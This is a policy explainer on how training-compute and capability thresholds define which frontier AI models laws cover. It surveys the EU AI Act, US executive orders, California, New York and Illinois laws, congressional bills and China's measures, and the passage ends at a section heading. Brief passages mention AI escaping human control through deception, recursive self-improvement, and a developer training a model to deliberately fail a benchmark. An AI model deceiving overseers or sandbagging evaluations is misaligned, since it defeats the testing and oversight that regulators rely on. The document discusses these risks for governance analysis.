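# Compute and Capability Thresholds for Regulating Frontier AI, and the Case For and Against a Global Development Ban

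## What are compute thresholds, capability thresholds and a development ban?

Compute thresholds and capability thresholds are two ways of defining which artificial intelligence (AI) models a rule covers. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties, extra scrutiny or a prohibition apply. A capability threshold is a stated ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and the rule covers any model that has it. A development ban forbids developers to build AI beyond some limit, which also has to be defined.

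Most AI software poses no danger of mass harm, so lawmakers concerned about such harm must first identify the few models that might cause it, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. They usually target frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. If regulators wait for evidence of harm to show which models are dangerous, the harm may already be severe or irreversible. For that reason, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, look for an indicator that regulators can measure before a model goes into use.

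### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, the developer feeds in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have made the model's output less wrong. The total computation used in this process is the model's training compute.

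The first and usually the largest stage is pre-training, in which the model practises predicting the next token across a huge body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science of general-purpose AI, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. To turn it into one, developers do post-training. They fine-tune the model on worked examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. The model then answers questions with its parameters fixed, a stage called use, or inference.

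Post-training used to need so little compute that it could be left out of estimates. Erben and colleagues put the fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, at about 1% of its pre-training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length, they cite about 20% of the whole budget. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came from post-training alone. The coding company Cursor reportedly disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute in reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, than in pre-training, but the source for this, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), is a marketing firm's article and therefore weak.

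Developers also spend heavily on work that never enters the finished model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. They estimated 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models accounted for most of the rest. These are shares of spending, and chips tend to sit idle more often in research than in a final run, so the final run's share of computing operations is probably somewhat higher.

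### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on a computer, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. A modest cluster can therefore pass a threshold stated in FLOP if it runs for long enough.

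For example, an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it processed can estimate its training compute without looking at the chips:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this estimate in their work on how performance grows with scale. The 6 comes from counting what happens to one parameter when one token passes through the model:

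- In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. That makes 2 operations.
- In the backward pass, which works out the correction, the computer first calculates how the error depends on the values flowing through that layer of the model. That takes another 2.
- It then calculates how the error depends on the parameter itself, for 2 more.

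*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, gives this derivation for a single layer. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reaches the same total by tripling the forward pass's 2 operations.

The formula leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues dropped that term because it is small when the model's internal width is much greater than a twelfth of the text length. This condition holds for most of Llama 3 405B's pre-training, where the model's width was 16,384 and a twelfth of the passage length, about 8,000 tokens, was under 700.

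Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figures for the middle-sized Llama 3, takes an estimated 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The largest Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports the same total.

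Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so N should count only the active parameters. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but activates 13 billion at a time, and it was trained on 17 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026) lists its training compute as 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

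For reinforcement learning, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the model's attempts, another to check them against a reference copy of the model, and then an ordinary training step. By the arithmetic above, that comes to about 10 operations per parameter per token instead of 6.

The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100, the chip used to train Llama 3, has a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. The Llama Team got between 380 and 430 trillion FLOP/s from each chip, around 40% of the top speed. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 800 chips a full year. The 405-billion-parameter run would take 16,384 H100s about 67 days of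 continuous use. Analysts often convert other chips into H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one H100.

A well-tuned pre-training run achieves the 40% figure, but other work falls far below it. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that the chips used for a much smaller model reached 21% of peak in pre-training and less than 10% in post-training. Post-training took about 1.7% as many chip-hours as pre-training but contributed about 0.6% of the total FLOP. An inspector who counted chip-hours and assumed 40% throughout would estimate nearly twice that model's actual compute.

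Estimators also have to agree on what to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training, and that fine-tuning adds little compute and is done repeatedly, often by other companies. The claim that fine-tuning adds little has weakened since 2024, as the DeepSeek figure shows. The European Commission's guidelines for model providers (2025) also count fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The guidelines exclude safety testing and failed experiments. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, which is wide enough to matter for a model near the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model above would cross 10^25 only if post-training added almost 60% to its pre-training compute, which was far-fetched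 when Meta trained it but is less so now.

Training totals exclude inference, the computation a model does when it is used. Generating a token takes only the forward pass, so the same 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP on a thousand-token answer, a tiny fraction of its training compute. But 45 billion such answers use as much compute as the whole pre-training run, and a service with 100 million users asking ten questions a day would use that much in a month and a half. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer would reach that total sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from this extra computation during inference.

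### Measuring what a model can do

Unlike a compute threshold, which is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, a capability threshold is based on what the model can do. Setting a capability threshold requires describing a worrying ability, deciding what level of it is too high, and choosing tests that would reveal it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, named some candidates: making it much easier for non-experts to acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

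Capability thresholds are closer than compute thresholds to what lawmakers care about, but capabilities are much harder to measure, and a conclusive test needs a trained model. A model can cross one threshold and not the other, since a huge training run may produce a harmless model and a small specialised model may be dangerous. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute as a cheap first filter before training starts, then testing the capabilities of the models above the compute threshold to help decide which safeguards they need.

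### What crossing a threshold sets off

A threshold only has an effect when a law attaches a consequence to it. The mildest consequence is a reporting requirement. The developer must tell the authorities that it is training, or plans to train, a model above the threshold, but can carry on without waiting for a reply. A stricter law also requires the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds and protect the model's parameters from theft, but the developer still decides whether to release it.

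A permission requirement moves that decision to the regulator. The developer cannot train the model, or cannot release it, until an official approves, so unresolved doubt delays the project. Under a prohibition, the developer cannot build the model and no official can approve it, however well it might have done in tests.

The same compute threshold can therefore impose a light burden in one law and a drastic one in another. If it covers a harmless model, a reporting rule takes some of the developer's time, while a prohibition keeps everyone from having the model. Heim and Koessler regard compute as too crude a proxy for risk to determine which precautions a model ultimately needs. They would let it trigger some early precautions, provided that developers can drop any that prove unnecessary. A ban based on a compute threshold would rely on compute much more heavily.

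### Ban, pause and pacing

Proposals to stop or slow AI development mostly concern superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though bills and draft treaties word it differently. Recursive self-improvement is a cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Scientific American, reporting on a statement by the AI company Anthropic, describes it as the point where AI can design and build its own successors with little human input. Anthropic warned that this could raise the risk of humans losing control, and said the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier development.

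Slowing, pausing and banning AI development are different policies. A global ban is an international prohibition on developing AI beyond a stated limit, with or without conditions for lifting it. A pause also stops development, but only until a set date or event. When a pause runs out, work resumes unless somebody acts to extend it, whereas a ban stays in force until governments agree to lift it. A prohibition that lasts "until it is safe" is in practice a ban if nobody can say what would satisfy that condition.

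Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that work on preventing risks needs time to catch up. He adds, "Progress will still seem fast." In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety. Eth compares pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. The rocket engine stands for recursive self-improvement. The economics blog Noahpinion calls whether to curb self-improvement the biggest question in the pacing debate.

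A hypothetical example shows how much the policies differ. Suppose the largest training run today uses 10^26 FLOP, and that the largest run would grow fourfold each year without these policies. The biggest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on the blog Inside Privacy. Fourfold growth is the lower end of the range Erben and colleagues give for 2018 to 2024.

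| Policy | Largest run after three years |
|---|---|
| No limit | 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| One-year pause, then growth at the old rate | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Pacing, with runs allowed to double each year | 8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Ban on anything larger than today's runs | 10^26 FLOP |

In this example, pacing limits compute more than the pause does. The pause figure is also optimistically low, since companies could keep buying chips during the idle year and restart with a jump in compute. Capability would not follow the table exactly in any of the four scenarios, because algorithmic efficiency keeps improving. Even under the ban, developers could keep making better models with 10^26 FLOP.

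## Which laws use thresholds, and what happens above them?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that use compute thresholds. Under each law, a developer above the threshold has to assess and disclose risks, but it can train and release its model without permission. The US federal government adopted a threshold in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. In 2026 it began restricting the release of particular models because of what officials thought those models could do.

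### The EU AI Act

The AI Act (2024) puts duties on a model's provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market. It sets two levels of duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products. At the lower level, providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The upper level covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and the 10^25 FLOP threshold applies at this level.

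The Act has no number for the lower level, so the Commission set one in its 2025 guidelines. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A hundred H100 chips would perform that much computation in about a month. The threshold is indicative, so a model above it that only transcribes speech is still too narrow to count as general-purpose.

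Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model falls into the upper level, systemic risk, if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators have no agreed test for this, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider that disputes the presumption has to show that its model lacks them.

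Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model meets the condition or when the provider learns that it will. The guidelines call for developers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run, so a company planning a run as large as that of the largest Llama 3 model would have to notify the Commission before the run began.

A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it has to show that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). For example, a company that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP on an inefficient run and ends up with a model well behind the leaders could submit benchmark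 results showing the gap. The duties still apply while the provider contests the presumption, and the model keeps its systemic-risk status if the Commission finds the evidence insufficient.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a less advanced model may still pose such risk through its reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act). An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should weigh, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes a high market impact once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. After six months, a provider with new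 reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

Article 55 sets out what providers of systemic-risk models must do:

- evaluate the model, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack

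Most large developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories have to define levels of risk, largely in terms of what a model can do, and say in advance what they will do at each level. They report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. So compute mostly determines which developers have to do a risk assessment, and a model's capabilities then determine which safeguards its developer needs. This is close to what Heim and Koessler proposed.

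Under the guidelines, anyone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the largest Llama 3, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly a thousand H100s running for a year. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. If the modifier cannot find out how much compute the original took, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model.

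Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model, is harder to deal with. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* (Harned, 2024) describes how a company could get around the Act by training a teacher above 10^25 FLOP, never offering it in the EU, and selling only the student. The guidelines close part of this gap by counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Technology's Legal Edge also interprets the rules to mean that a smaller variant of a model counts as general-purpose if the larger one did. Even so, a capable student might stay below 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission would then have to designate it by decision.

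The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments each have at least three months to block it. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, but it contains no formula for setting the new figure. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically (cited in Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in September 2026, when Ansari (2026) surveyed threshold laws in *Beyond Training*.

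These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can now also demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw one.

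The Commission still depends heavily on what companies tell it. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to verify reported compute figures or to check that a company has disclosed all its training runs. A whistleblower or a suspicious benchmark score would probably expose a hidden run before any technical monitoring did.

### Executive Order 14110

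President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls it the first real-world example of a compute threshold. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make demands of industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the government about current and planned training runs, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and how the model performed in safety tests, but they did not need approval.

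The order had three numbers, all of them provisional until the Commerce Department wrote its own definitions:

- 10^26 FLOP for models in general
- 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- 10^20 FLOP/s for computing clusters, measured at their theoretical top speed

Models trained on biological sequences are much smaller than large language models, and some could be directly relevant to designing pathogens. A general threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed almost all of them.

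The cluster rule covered machines linked at more than 100 gigabits per second within a single data centre. A cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20 FLOP/s and, at 40% of that speed, could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days. In effect, the rule required reports on any site that could train a covered model in about a month. But a company could fall outside the rule by splitting the same chips between two data centres. Harned thought this gap would matter more as developers learned to train across several sites.

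President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. There is little evidence for Ansari's claim that the order showed governments can administer reporting based on compute. Companies began reporting in early 2024, but the Commerce Department did not propose a detailed reporting rule until that September and never finalized it.

### SB 1047 and its veto

California's legislature passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered a model if training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The final text required both conditions, although Harned describes them as alternatives. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

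When legislators wrote the bill, its compute and cost conditions nearly coincided. Harned cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that a 10^26 FLOP run would cost $70 million to $100 million. But as computing got cheaper, the cost condition would have exempted ever larger models. If the price per operation halved, a run would need at least about 2 × 10^26 FLOP to cost $100 million.

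A developer above the threshold would have had to write and follow a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. It would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued violators. These requirements went well beyond disclosure, but the developer would still have been the first to judge whether its model was safe to release.

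Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where and how people used a model, so it would impose strict rules on a large model doing something trivial but none on a small one making critical decisions.

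Both objections are to the threshold itself, but a year later Newsom signed a law with the same 10^26 figure, so the threshold alone cannot have been the obstacle. The new law differed mainly in how it treated developers above that figure.

### State laws that add a revenue test

That law, SB 53 (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications the developer later makes, which matters now that post-training takes a larger share of compute. For example, a model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold.

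A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training such a model. It must then publish a report on each new frontier model it releases, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The rest of the law applies only to *large* frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also summarize for the state the risks from models they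 use internally. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

The two tests sort companies in ways that have little to do with danger:

| Hypothetical developer | Largest model | Annual revenue | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established technology company | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $10 billion | None as a frontier developer |
| Growing start-up | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | Model reports and incident reports |
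| Well-funded laboratory with no product | 10^27 FLOP | $0 | Incident reports, and model reports if it releases anything |
| Leading AI company | 10^27 FLOP | $10 billion | All of the above, plus a published framework and internal-use summaries |

The revenue test spares companies costly paperwork that they might struggle to pay for. But it also exempts a laboratory with no product, which could raise billions from investors, train one of the most capable models in the world and use it only in-house without having to publish a safety framework.

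The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the legislature in June 2025 measured developers by what they spent on computing, and it also covered some cheaper models distilled from a frontier model. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same 10^26 FLOP and $500 million thresholds. According to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration.

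Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026 (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). It too takes effect at the start of 2027. In all three states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the revenue test appears only in the definition of a large frontier developer, so smaller companies above the compute threshold still have the basic duties. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) describes as the first such requirement in a state law.

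None of the three states can refuse permission for a model under these laws. A developer that publishes an honest account of serious risks, follows its own framework and reports its incidents has largely complied, even if an outside expert would consider the model too dangerous to release.

### Federal action in 2026

The Trump administration at first treated most AI regulation as an obstacle to competing with China. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, traces this policy through the AI Action Plan of July 2025, an executive order that December and a set of legislative recommendations in March 2026. But by that summer the administration was intervening in individual releases, which Biden's order had never provided for.

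On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. A developer can then ask whether its unreleased model qualifies as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the government gets access for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

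This threshold is based only on capability. A developer cannot calculate its score on a secret test months ahead, the way it can calculate its FLOP. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, says that the administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration that month to complain about its opaque standards, according to Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office (*Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November, according to The Information ("Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework", November 2026).

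On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", October 2026). Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic probably withdrew the model from everyone because a public service cannot easily tell which of its users are foreign. It restored both models on 1 July.

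No published threshold set off the ban. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes it to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that it was partly a way to hurt Anthropic, which had been feuding with the administration for almost a year over limits on military use of its models. The article objects to the method. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but officials imposed this ban after the release and under no stated standard.

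OpenAI received similar treatment before release. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Lawfare, the Center for American Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation all conclude that the voluntary system works as licensing in practice. They seem right, because a company that has watched the government take a rival's model off the market has a strong reason to volunteer.

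*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force, the SI Force, has since also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley would have required federal evaluation of any model above 10^26 FLOP, regardless of the developer's revenue (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). By December 2026, three further proposals were competing. Hashim and colleagues find that all three share a basic structure: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating advanced models, and a power to block dangerous ones. All three leave stronger state laws in place. None goes as far as the ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg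 Casar have proposed.

**The FRONTIER Act** has the most detailed thresholds. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models above 10^26 FLOP, counting later training as California does. It then sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

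| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each model and on critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and have it audited annually |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

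The spending test reflects what a developer is building more closely than California's revenue test does. A developer with high spending and modest sales would count as large under the spending test, but one with no sales would still fall outside the upper levels.

The verification organisation must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and needs fresh findings for each renewal. Violations cost up to $10 million a day. The bill therefore uses compute to decide which models to supervise, but stopping one requires evidence of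 danger.

Under the bill's July text, officials could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. They would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of gains in algorithmic efficiency. Those gains are a reason to raise the thresholds, because they make the capabilities of earlier frontier models common, but also a reason to lower them, because they let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold.

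The July version would also have stopped states from imposing their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting, and a summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Trahan has since revised the bill to preserve stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

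**The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, is a licensing law that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute would at least give developers a procedure they could cite.

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the **SAFE AI Act** on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes the bill's scope as frontier models and gives no compute figure. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any use, including internal use. The models would have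 to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

It is also the only one of the three bills that deals with the pace of development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as allowing the Center to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth needs a different kind of threshold, because officials would have to measure how fast capabilities are growing as well as how advanced they are. The Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect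 after 18 months. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest training run would use eight times as much compute by then.

Where to set a federal compute threshold remains contested. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft bill that set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and that he said Anthropic had written. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports his warning that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The objection has some force against a compute threshold used alone, because training runs of 10^25 FLOP keep getting cheaper, but it is much weaker if the heavier duties also depend on revenue or spending.

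### China

China regulates generative AI mainly according to who can use it. Its interim measures of August 2023 cover services offered to the public in China, but not systems a company develops and uses internally. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Under technical guidance on testing from 2024, for example, a provider should keep at least 2,000 test questions, and its model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse.

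China already requires something close to permission before release, but much of the testing concerns unlawful or politically sensitive content. A small public chatbot can need clearance even though a far more capable model used only inside a laboratory does not. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* noted signs that Chinese policy circles were interested in compute thresholds, but the 2023 measures don't include any.

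### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Trigger | Consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10^23 FLOP and ability to generate text, speech, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP (contestable), or Commission designation | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
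| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 FLOP; over 10^23 for biological data; clusters of 10^20 FLOP/s | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, audits, limits on release | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Model and incident reports; published framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
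| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compute, with a revenue test for large developers | Similar duties, plus annual audits from 2028 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Result on a classified cyber benchmark | Government access up to 30 days before release | In effect; officially voluntary, framework unpublished |
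| Export controls on Anthropic | Commerce Department decision, no published threshold | Withdrawal of two models | Models restored July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 FLOP, with revenue and spending levels (July text) | Reports, audits, outside verification, emergency suspension | Bill, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Approval required first | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external use of a frontier model | Government testing, binding standards, possible limits on capability growth | Discussion draft |
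| China's interim measures | Public service that could influence opinion | Security assessment and algorithm filing | In force since August 2023 |

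## Why was training compute chosen, and does it still track danger?

Lawmakers chose training compute mainly because developers can estimate it before a model exists. The harm a model could do depends on its abilities and on who uses it, and nobody can observe those until training is well under way. Heim and Koessler made the case for using compute as a proxy in 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and some parts of their argument have held up much better than others.

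### The case for counting compute

Bigger training runs tend to produce more capable models. Heim and Koessler argue that these models are riskier because they can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals, and because people rely on them for more, so failures do more damage. Compute is also easy to estimate before training, because a developer has to plan the model's size and the amount of data before committing tens of thousands of chips. A law can therefore require precautions during training, such as protecting the parameters from theft, instead of waiting for the finished model.

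Training compute is fairly hard to game. A company could train its model to fail a benchmark while leaving its other abilities intact, but if it cuts training compute without improving its methods, it gets a weaker, less dangerous model. Outsiders can also check the figure, at least when the developer rents its chips, because a cloud provider can see how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data.

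A compute threshold also spares small developers, because compute costs money. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. They call that rate optimistic, and their estimates exclude staff and experiments. Few start-ups or university groups could pay even these amounts. This protection weakens over time as compute gets cheaper. According to an estimate they cite, the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, and at that rate the $70 million run would cost $7 million after seven years.

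### How compute predicts capability

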